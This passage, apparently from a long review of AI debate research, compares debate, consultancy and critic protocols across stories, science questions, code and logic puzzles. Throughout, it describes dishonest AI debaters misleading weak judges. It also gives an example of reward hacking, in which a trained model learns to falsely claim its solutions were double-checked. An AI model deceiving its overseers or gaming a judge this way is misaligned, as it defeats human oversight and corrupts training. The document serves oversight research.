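Other tests on QuALITY gave mixed results. Radhakrishnan saw no strong relation between debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy, and suspected the models were too weak. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) did find a strong correlation (0.89) among debating strategies evolved to win, but that figure comes from a small model tested on ten questions.

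More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Some of this is arithmetic. In a debate, a point for one side is a point against the other, so two equally matched debaters can both improve without the judge becoming more gullible. A consultant has no opponent, and since half of its assigned answers are wrong, a judge who always agrees will be right exactly half the time. Suppose that a judge accepts 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. It agrees with the consultant 90% of the time, and its accuracy is

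(94 + 14) / 2 = 54%

These numbers are invented, but they are probably close to what happened. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that Khan and colleagues' model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Its 54% accuracy with consultancy therefore partly reflects how credulous it was, and the ten-point gap for human judges is a fairer estimate of what the opponent adds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a later study on QuALITY, trained a better-calibrated judge before training the debaters.

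Arithmetic is only part of the explanation, because selecting consultants for persuasiveness helped them more when they argued for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers, leaving more room to improve at defending wrong ones. This matters for oversight because developers apply a similar pressure when they train a lone adviser on people's approval.

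### Debates that judges got wrong

Khan and colleagues' human judges chose the wrong answer 161 times, in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The researchers read the transcripts of all these cases and noted what had gone wrong, often finding several causes for one verdict.

In 67% of the misjudged debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often leaving out a line from the story that would have settled the matter. In 26%, that debater had not properly answered its opponent, and in 25% the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The judge could ask whether anything in the story pointed the other way, but if the consultant produced nothing, she couldn't tell whether it was hiding evidence or there was none.

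Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern among people, in a smaller sample of about 25 misjudged debates. The honest debater, who had the right answer, missed useful evidence in 46% of them. Judges were at fault more often than in the later study. In 38% of the debates they overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% they ended the debate after one round, before either debater could expose the other's lies.

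Both teams concluded that better debaters should make judges more accurate. That is plausible where the debater missed a good quotation. But a better debater is also better at defending wrong answers, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not have found the most effective ways to deceive. Skill may also not be enough for some questions. In 26% of Khan and colleagues' misjudged debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

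Human judges had some idea of when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them. A developer could use debate to settle the questions that judges answer confidently and send the rest for closer checking. Filtering by confidence worked less well for model judges, which were overconfident.

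### An able judge who lacks only the story

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the abstract of Khan and colleagues' paper overstated the result. In a comment on the paper's online announcement, he objected that the set-up in effect assumes the judge is as intelligent as the AI but has less information, which may not be true of future systems. He suggested testing debate on physics questions with a weaker model as judge, and comparing the results with the judge answering alone.

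Before turning to stories, Khan and colleagues tried debate without a hidden text, and it mostly failed. They used GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten sets of questions, including parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Debate was less accurate than GPT-4 answering alone on every set except one, a test of common misconceptions. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did no better on MMLU when it read debates between copies of GPT-4. On graduate-level science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively.

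Dan Valentine, one of the paper's lead authors, agreed with Greenblatt that debate needed testing in other domains, but did not think these failures were strong evidence. The team had spent only a few weeks on the experiments and had not trained any models to debate. Valentine also thought the models of the time were poorly suited to the test, because a judge much weaker than GPT-4 could not follow the debates reliably and GPT-4 itself was as capable as the debaters. Greenblatt explained the failures similarly, so the two disagreed mainly about how much the QuALITY result had established.

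Valentine also described a test that researchers could run once GPT-5 existed. GPT-5 would debate before a GPT-4 judge on tasks where GPT-5 was much better. Nothing would be hidden from the judge, so this would test a capability gap directly. If GPT-4 did no better with the debates than alone, Valentine would think less of debate as a method.

The researchers had recognised the need to test debate in other domains before Khan and colleagues published. Samuel Bowman's 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, listed cross-domain transfer among the next steps for AI debaters. Bowman had worked on all the human-judged QuALITY debates described here. Radhakrishnan called new tasks the "really crucial and obvious next step" and outlined an experiment in which developers would train a judge on tasks with known answers, then freeze it and let the debaters practise on a new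 kind of task. If the judge became reliable there too, its skill at assessing arguments would have carried over to a subject it had not been trained on.

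## The same debate protocol on nine kinds of question

Bowman and colleagues had already tested a simpler oversight method on stories and other material in 2022. People chatted with an unreliable AI assistant before answering multiple-choice questions. One group answered QuALITY questions, with five minutes for each, and the other answered MMLU exam questions. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it.

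| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Pooled vote of people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In both domains, people with the assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant alone, but they checked its claims differently. With a story, they asked for a quotation or searched the text for a word the assistant had used. The exam questions came with no text to search, so they looked for inconsistencies by clearing the assistant's memory and asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question. They learned to trust it on facts and distrust its arithmetic.

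Checking against a text seems to have worked a little better. On QuALITY, the assisted participants' average confidence was 75%, close to their accuracy. On MMLU it was 80%, somewhat above their accuracy. Pooling their votes added nine points on QuALITY but less than three on MMLU, perhaps because the assistant misled several people in the same way.

The results may overstate how well the method works. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not, although their accuracy barely improved as they went along. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group who had scored far higher than the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and so had the least to gain from an assistant.

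### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, made a much broader comparison in 2024. They tested debate on nine sets of questions, using 128 questions from each and giving the judge two possible answers. The sets fall into three groups:

- **Hidden text:** QuALITY; BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; and a version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in which the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the answer.
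- **No source text:** the original GPQA; MMLU; TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models to repeat common falsehoods; PrOntoQA, a set of logic exercises; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
- **Images:** MMMU, which has college-level questions about pictures and diagrams that the judge could also see.

The mathematics task was also a simple test of reading code. One problem was to find how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The judge saw two short programs and had to choose the one that gave the right answer (five hours). In the logic exercises, the right answer was a chain of reasoning, and the wrong one was the same chain with "is" and "is not" swapped.

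Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. The team compared six protocols. In four of them, the judge answered alone, read the hidden text and answered, questioned an assigned consultant, or read a debate. The other two were open consultancy and a new variant, open debate.

### What carried over from QuALITY

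Debate beat assigned consultancy in all three groups. The evidence is weakest for images, where there was only one task and Kenton and colleagues call the difference statistically significant in their main text but not in their appendix.

When judges could not see the text, they also did better with debate than answering alone, except for Gemma 7B. The QuALITY result therefore extends to encyclopedia articles and scientific explanations, and to a different family of models. But every judge, even a weak one, did better still when it read the text, so debate is a poor substitute for showing the judge the evidence when that is possible.

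Without a hidden text, most of the benefit disappeared. The table compares debate with the same judge answering alone.

| Judge | Hidden text | No source text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11). Khan and colleagues had found a similar result in their brief trials without a hidden text.

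Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the two judges of middling capability. They thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, so there was no capability gap for debate to close. This is reasonable, but debate gave one of the two remaining judges a barely significant improvement and the other none. Debate still ranked above assigned consultancy in new domains, but its benefit to the judge mostly did not carry over.

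The link between persuasive debaters and accurate judges was also weaker. The team rated five debaters in a small tournament, and all five were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. On QuALITY, Khan and colleagues had found that this advantage grew with a debater's overall rating. Here it grew only slightly, if at all, on the tasks with hidden text, and showed no clear trend on the others. Higher-rated debaters made the judge more accurate when the text was hidden. When the judge could see the whole problem, and so depended less on the debaters, their ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy changed little.

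Choosing the most persuasive of four candidate arguments raised a debater's rating but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues considered this a mildly bad sign for debate as a training method, because such selection is an easy substitute for training debaters to win. Three rounds of debate were also no better than one, so these debaters apparently gained little from replying to each other, unlike Alice and Bob in the prime-counting example.

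### The same science questions with and without a text

The two versions of GPQA come closest to a direct test of hidden information. In both, a judge answering alone sees a science question and two answers. The debaters must rely on what they know in one version, but can quote the expert's explanation in the other. If debate helps more in the second version, the explanation is the likely reason, since the subject and difficulty are the same.

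Kenton and colleagues charted the results for each task without giving exact numbers, and drew no separate conclusion from this pair. The main evidence that hidden information explains debate's success is therefore the difference between the groups, but the groups also differ in subject and difficulty.

Even a large difference between the two versions would have two possible explanations. The expert's text gives the judge verified quotations, but it also tells the debaters which answer is right and why, so the honest debater can argue better. An experimenter could separate these effects by showing the debaters the explanation but forbidding them to quote it. If the judge still improved, better arguments would explain some of the difference.

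### Who made the mistakes

On QuALITY, most misjudged debates involved an honest debater who had chosen its quotations badly. By contrast, when Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on the logic exercises that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, they found that the judge itself had made a logical error in 11. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge had failed to act on it.

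A judge who cannot follow a correct objection is a bigger problem for oversight than a badly chosen quotation. A better debater can find a better quotation, but putting the objection more skilfully will not help that judge much. Debate assumes that judging a specific objection is easier than solving the whole problem, which was apparently not true often enough for these exercises. However, the sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often the judge did use a correct objection.

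The team also read 12 misjudged debates from TruthfulQA. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had found a reading that suited its answer. In two others, the judge overlooked part of the question after the dishonest debater encouraged it to. In one, settling the dispute required an outside source, which the judge couldn't check.

### Letting the AI choose its answer

In these comparisons the experimenters decided which answer each AI defended. A developer training a model would more likely let it give its own answer and reward it if the judge agreed. Open debate imitates this by having one debater defend the answer the model would give if asked directly, while an opponent must defend the other. Kenton and colleagues sorted their existing debates by which side the model would have chosen, rather than running new ones.

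The model's own answer was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of those without a source text and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, where nobody argued against the model, judges were about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

Rejecting right answers has a cost, because the model is usually right. Suppose, for illustration, that 84% of its answers are right. In open consultancy the judge accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong. In open debate the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The judge's overall accuracy is then

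open consultancy: 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10 ≈ 0.77

open debate: 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.40 ≈ 0.74

The judge is right slightly more often in consultancy than in open debate. But if the model is rewarded whenever the judge accepts its answer, consultancy rewards wrong answers as much as right ones, so training gives the model no reason to prefer the truth. In this example, open debate rewards right answers a third more than wrong ones, so it provides a better training signal despite the judge's lower accuracy.

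Kenton and colleagues' judges were also worse at rejecting wrong answers that a consultant had chosen than wrong answers that the experimenters had assigned. This is probably because a capable model makes its own mistakes on harder questions, where the judge is also likely to go wrong, while an assigned wrong answer may be to an easy question. Tests with assigned answers may therefore underestimate how often a judge would accept a model's real mistakes.

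Fabien Roger, who had proposed open consultancy, was not surprised that it failed to catch such mistakes. In the online discussion of the study, he told Kenton and colleagues that the method was meant to draw out what a model believes, not to find errors in those beliefs. He said that if developers are confident the AI knows more than the judge, they could train it to be convincing and then trust the answer it chooses. Kenton and colleagues replied that they were interested in the feedback the consultant would receive during training. The exchange also led them to look for bugs, and their corrected results showed higher judge accuracy in open consultancy.

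They still disagreed about what open debate adds, but both sides wanted to know what effect training would have. Roger's preferred experiment was to train a consultant to be as convincing as possible while letting it pick its side. It might learn to argue for what it believes, or for whichever answer is easiest to convince the judge of. Nobody trained a model in the 2024 study, so its results don't show which would happen.

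Kenton and colleagues gave other reasons to treat their results as provisional. The judges were all models trained mainly to answer questions directly. Practice at judging debates might improve their performance, and people might judge differently, so debate could do better than it did here. But developers had also trained the debaters to be honest, which may have made them poor advocates for wrong answers. A model that was good at deception might have misled the judges more often.

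### A fairer comparison than assigned consultancy

Debate's most consistent success on the nine tasks was against assigned consultancy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* argues that this shows little more than that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only one, which is wrong half the time. Debate may have no advantage over other kinds of consultancy. On code and logic puzzles, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions.

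According to the benchmark study, the judge's accuracy is a flawed measure of a protocol, because a judge can score well just by trusting a capable AI. In a quick trial on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time.

The proposed alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

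Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability she gives to the wrong answer after an AI has argued for that. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A judge who believes whatever the AI argues gives both answers a probability of 1, so the difference is zero.

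The researchers tried this on 100 problems from GSM8K, for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote plausible wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and stronger models argued, some with a calculator that the judge did not have. The results below use a variant of the measure, 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), so a perfect protocol would score 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
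| One argument from one AI | 1.23 |
| Assigned consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate scored highest, but only slightly above the unaided judge. The scores imply that the judge's average probability for the right answer rose from about 81% to between 84% and 86%. Kenton and colleagues likewise found little or no benefit when the judge can see the whole problem. The result is preliminary because it rests on only 100 questions.

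Consultancy did far worse than a single argument with no discussion. The researchers concluded that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. This may be right, but the instructions also differed. Consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct and that their only goal was to convince the judge. The prompt for single arguments was less blunt.

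### Asking the AIs to settle it themselves

If judges struggle to follow an argument between stronger models, the models can try to resolve it first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a protocol for this based on human mediation. Two AI consultants start with different answers. At each turn they look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the exchange and decides.

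The team used 620 hard questions from GPQA and two newer collections: SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept only questions that exactly one of the two consultants had answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, both much weaker than the consultants. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
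|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Separate arguments from both consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always taking the better consultant's answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The judge scored much higher with each of the three forms of help than alone, partly because the consultants had narrowed the choice to two answers, one of them right. A judge guessing between those two would score 50%, and debate did no better than that on these questions. It also did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments.

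Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, consultants and question set, but with GPT-4o and Claude it did slightly worse than separate arguments. On average, a judge who knew which consultant was generally better and always took that consultant's first answer would have done better still.

The benefit also depended on the judge. In Jiang and colleagues' further comparison with the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the weakest judge on each question set did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while stronger judges did about three points better with debate. This result and the errors on the logic exercises both suggest that debate needs a judge that can follow the argument.

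Disagreement resolution avoids that problem by leaving the judge very little to do. The consultants agreed on 607 questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer on 605. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the consultants had agreed on the right answer. When they agreed on a wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge nearly always accepted it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are generally honest, and acknowledge that dishonest ones would defeat both this protocol and debate.

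## Debate over computer code and logic puzzles

Code is a harder test for debate than a story hidden from the judge, because a judge can read every line of code and still not know what it does. In 2024 a group at New York University tried debate on people with no programming experience. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (Rein, 2024) describes two pilots and explains why the group then dropped the project.

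### Judges who could not program

The team took short functions from two collections of programming exercises, HumanEval and the harder APPS, and chose one input for each. GPT-4 invented a plausible wrong output. The judge saw the function, the input and both outputs, and had to pick the real output with help from either two debaters or one assigned consultant. She could also search the web. One of the functions, with its variables renamed, was this:

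```
def f(text):
    parts = re.split(r'[.?!]\s*', text)
    return sum(part[0:2] == 'I ' for part in parts)
```

The code splits a text into sentences and counts those that begin with the word "I". The input was "Hello world", and the possible outputs were 0 and 1. A consultant assigned to defend 1 told the judge that the input met the condition through an "abstract logic". The judge repeatedly asked for a justification, but the consultant kept talking about metaphor and interpretation. She decided that the consultant had no solid evidence, which she could tell without understanding the code.

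Five judges gave 20 verdicts in each pilot, on only four questions.

| Pilot | Questions | Model | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | HumanEval | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Second | APPS | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |

Debate did worse both times, but by only three verdicts in total, which could easily be chance. Rein also has a better reason not to count this as evidence against debate. The pilots were meant to imitate a future in which an AI understands far more than its overseer and could exploit that. There, a lone consultant arguing for a false answer should often fool the judge. These consultants almost never did, which left little for an opponent to expose. In the second pilot, judges on average gave the right answer a probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it, and only about 66% when the consultant argued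 for it.

The models were bad at lying, partly because their developers had trained them not to. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides. Harder questions led to fewer refusals but more mistakes by the honest debater. The team gave the dishonest model a record of the program running, with values altered to fit the false answer, but it still made obvious errors. The judge noticed, for example, when one consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5.

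Both wrong verdicts in the first debate pilot concerned a function that appears to convert a number to another base. Converting 8 to base 3 should give 22, but the function returns 222 because it subtracts the base instead of dividing by it. The false answer was therefore what anyone who recognised the function's apparent purpose would expect, and it was probably the easiest false answer in the set to defend.

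Rein thought a proper test would need models deliberately trained to mislead. A skilled liar could have made up rules for the programming language, and these judges hardly used the search engine that might have exposed the made-up rules.

### A critic who may agree

Another option is to stop asking models to lie. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes its own solution to a problem, so every wrong answer is a real mistake. A critic, a second copy of the same model, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The judge sees the whole problem and solution but can't run the code. The main comparison is with open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

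This protocol differs from the original idea of debate because the critic may agree and both models can win. When the team described the work online in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments said it sounded like "a scaffolded grader" and that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case. The team accepted that the protocol is not adversarial. Their results concern whether an honest second opinion helps a weak judge, and provide little evidence about whether the judge could withstand a model determined to deceive it.

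The team used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counts as right if it passes a set of hidden tests. Each logic puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. An answer is right only if every cell is right.

Elasky and colleagues chose their tasks after poor results on code in a mostly negative study a few months earlier. In one condition of that study, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate between two proposers, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% with no speeches. They suggested that a judge who watches two confident models argue assumes one of them is right. In the later paper, Elasky and colleagues blamed faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in BigCodeBench,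 the source of the problems. An automated review flagged 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both endpoints, which gives ten days from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge approved them, but the answer key counted this as an error.

### Macro-F1

Because plain accuracy flatters a judge who accepts everything, Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for right programs and one for wrong programs:

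F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

In detecting wrong programs, a hit is a wrong program the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right program she rejects, and a miss is a wrong program she accepts. In detecting right programs, a hit is a right program she accepts, a false alarm is a wrong program she accepts, and a miss is a right program she rejects.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the judge sees 70 right programs and 30 wrong ones.

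| Invented verdicts | Right programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 66 | 4 | 21 | 9 |
| Debate | 66 | 4 | 12 | 18 |

With consultancy, the F1 for right programs is 132 / (132 + 21 + 4) ≈ 0.84, and for wrong programs it is 18 / (18 + 4 + 21) ≈ 0.42. Macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.63. With debate, the scores are about 0.89 and 0.69, and macro-F1 is 0.79. Macro-F1 is 16 points higher with debate, while accuracy is only nine points higher (84% versus 75%), because macro-F1 gives more weight to errors on the smaller class.

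The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might unfairly favour debate, since it rewards a judge for accepting and rejecting in more balanced proportions, even if she is guessing. In reply, the team calculated how random guessers with the same acceptance rates would score on one of the code pairings. Guessing would have given debate an advantage of about one point, while its actual advantage was 14. Plain accuracy also rose significantly in the pairings where macro-F1 did, but by less (about 8 to 11 points).

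### Five pairs of models

In every pairing, the debaters were better than the judge at solving the problems. "Answer only" means the judge saw the solution but no speeches. False positives are given as a share of all verdicts, not of wrong answers.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate (change from consultancy) | False positives, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
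| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 (+14.0 points) | 16.0% to 8.7% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 (+14.0) | 18.3% to 8.3% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 (+15.7) | 27.7% to 18.5% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 (+1.4) | 13.5% to 13.5% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 (−0.2) | 13.3% to 14.9% |

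In three pairings, debate clearly helped a judge who could already see everything, but it had no measurable effect in the other two. In the nine-task comparison of 2024, debate had mostly failed to help such a judge.

Debate's advantage on code depends on the judge's prompt. The experimenters originally told the judge to distrust the proposer and look for counterexamples, which made it reject good programs in consultancy. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. They treat 7.3 as the safer estimate for that pairing, so their overall range is 7 to 16 points.

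In the successful pairings, debate led to 7.3 to 10.0 points fewer false positives than consultancy, while rejections of right answers barely changed. This reduction is useful for training, but consultancy can itself cause false positives. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, 16.0% of its verdicts were false positives, slightly fewer than the 18.5% after debate. Debate still improved on that baseline overall because rejections of right answers fell from 21.0% of verdicts to 0.8%.

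One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The program had to build a tree of n points in which the subtree sizes add up to a given total s. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. The top point's subtree has size n, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has size at least 1, so the total can't be less than 2n − 1. The program refused only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases from the problem, added a trivial one, and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program accepted this total, although the minimum is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

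### Whether replies matter

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, verdicts in the successful pairings stayed the same 94% to 99% of the time, and macro-F1 hardly changed. In practice, the useful protocol was an answer followed by one critique, which is close to what OpenAI's CriticGPT gives human code reviewers. In a preliminary test on code, adding a second independent consultant to argue for the proposer, instead of a critic, brought no significant gain with one judge and worsened a weaker judge's performance.

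In Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), the researchers had a model write many solutions to each problem, kept those that a weak judge scored highest, and checked whether they were correct. On programming problems, stronger selection by the judge alone made the chosen solutions worse, because it favoured solutions that the judge wrongly scored highly. Adding a critic corrected this. Letting the model that wrote the solutions reply to the critic raised accuracy further on code and on an older set of ARC puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. The main results come from 28 questions, so the pattern may not hold with more.

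The critics' instructions may explain the difference between the studies. Arcadia Alignment forbade critics to concede, so they had to attack good solutions as well as bad ones, and a reply could expose a false attack. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with a good solution, which left fewer false attacks for a reply to expose. Replies may also help more in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that an extra round of debate during training could make up for a weaker judge.

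### Two conditions for a useful critic

Checking a solution was easier than writing one for every model in the study, including those in the pairings where debate failed, so this can't explain why debate succeeded in other pairings. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead.

The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. To measure this, the team compared the macro-F1 of the critic's stance with that of a judge shown only the answer. In the successful pairings, the critic was clearly better. With the gpt-oss models it was slightly worse than the judge, and with the smaller Qwen models it was better by only 0.7 points.

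The judge must also check the critic's claims, not just repeat them. The team had Claude Opus read samples of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. Judges in the successful pairings had checked in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after debate. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate, so it checked less when it had a critic to rely on.

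A critic's correct objection can fail to persuade such a judge. In one example, a program printed 4 when its input was 0, but the right output was 1. The critic raised this case, though it misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table of checks, in which it claimed that the program handled 0 separately and printed 1. The program had no line that did this, but the judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

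### Does the explanation hold?

There were only five pairings. Both conditions held in three of them and both failed in the other two, so the data can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The team also derived the conditions from these pairings, so testing them would require new pairings. The successful pairings contained the most capable models, so debate may simply work once the models are good enough. *When does debate help a weak judge?* refers to a capability threshold. Jiang and colleagues' results also fit a threshold, since their stronger judges gained more from debate than from disagreement resolution and their weakest judges did not.

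One further experiment does separate the critic's advantage from general capability. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the successful code pairing with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The gain from debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge was already much better without a critic. If only capability mattered, the gain should have been at least as large as before. The new judge's score after debate was 0.84, almost the same as the weaker judge's. This supports the first condition, that a critic helps little when the judge is nearly as capable as the critic.

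The evidence for the second condition is weaker. In a June 2026 rewrite of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the successful Qwen judge's recall on code (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some drop was to be expected, since problems that fool a critic are probably harder, but the team concluded that the judge was probably "rubber stamping" the critic despite instructions to verify. That seems to conflict with the finding that the judge checked nearly every time, but the checking rates above cover only correct verdicts, so they can't show what the judge did when the critic misled it. No human had yet checked the AI reviewer's labels either.

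If the judge mostly copies the critic, the protocol works as well as the critic and the judge adds little oversight. An example from Arcadia Alignment shows how this can go unnoticed. A program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. The critic tested it on three points in a row, starting in the middle. The formula gives 6, the critic said the true value was 4, and the judge gave the program no chance of being right. The program was wrong, but the critic had also miscalculated. The walk needs one step to reach one end and an average of four more to reach the other, so the true value is 5. The researchers presented this as a critic successfully computing a counterexample. The judge could only answer yes or no in this test, so it had no space to check the calculation.

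Critics also objected to right answers more often in the code debates (3.0% to 10.7% of them) than in the logic debates (at most 1.7%). Elasky and colleagues think this is because a judge who can't run a program can find a false step-by-step account of it plausible, while a false claim about a grid is hard to sustain against several worked examples. Different models took part in the two domains, though, which may account for some of the difference.

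The June rewrite also added olympiad mathematics, and with that task included, debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. In one of the new wins, the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 was 0.68 with consultancy and 0.75 with debate. But the judge also scored 0.75 when it saw only the answer, so debate only avoided the harm done by consultancy's one-sided defence.

### Work that no program can check

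Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic because a program can mark the answers, but their longer-term interest is in research proposals, experimental plans and long projects. They suggest that a critic could give the judge something smaller to assess by pointing out a hidden causal assumption in a proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment. They call this a hypothesis, and their experiments did not test it.

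They also recommend an audit before anyone relies on debate for a new kind of work. The developer would take a small sample of items with known answers, measure whether the critic classifies them better than the judge does, and read transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is sensible advice for code, but for research proposals, someone would first have to judge which ones in the sample are sound, which is what the critic was supposed to help with.

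In pilot debates on mathematics problems, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. This also happened with olympiad problems released in the previous few months, which the team collected to rule out memorised answers. A critic that correctly attacked the reasoning would lose, because the answer key covers only the final result. The team therefore proposes to move next to mathematics marked step by step, and to long records of AI agents writing code, where a critic might find an undocumented change or an attempt to cheat a test.

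## Training models through debate, from stories to mathematics

Most of the debaters described so far were ordinary language models instructed to argue. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had proposed a more ambitious method: training models by having them debate copies of themselves, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Instructing a model to debate is much cheaper than training it to, but the results may not predict what happens in training.

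A weakness in the judge does little harm if the models rarely exploit it. Suppose a judge tends to accept any solution that claims to have been double-checked. A model that is only following instructions might write this in one solution out of a hundred, and the experimenter would hardly notice. If the model is trained on the judge's verdicts, that solution earns a high reward, so the model makes the claim more often and may eventually make it every time. RLHF carries the same risk with human raters.

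Debate may also help more in training than a test with instructions suggests, because a critic that rarely changes a verdict could still keep training from rewarding a bad habit. Training also has a different measure of success. Google DeepMind's Kenton and colleagues use the critic only during training and afterwards keep only the model's first answer, so they care mainly about whether those answers improve. Arcadia Alignment points out that answers can improve even if the judge doesn't, as long as its verdicts favour right answers on average.

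### Debaters trained on stories

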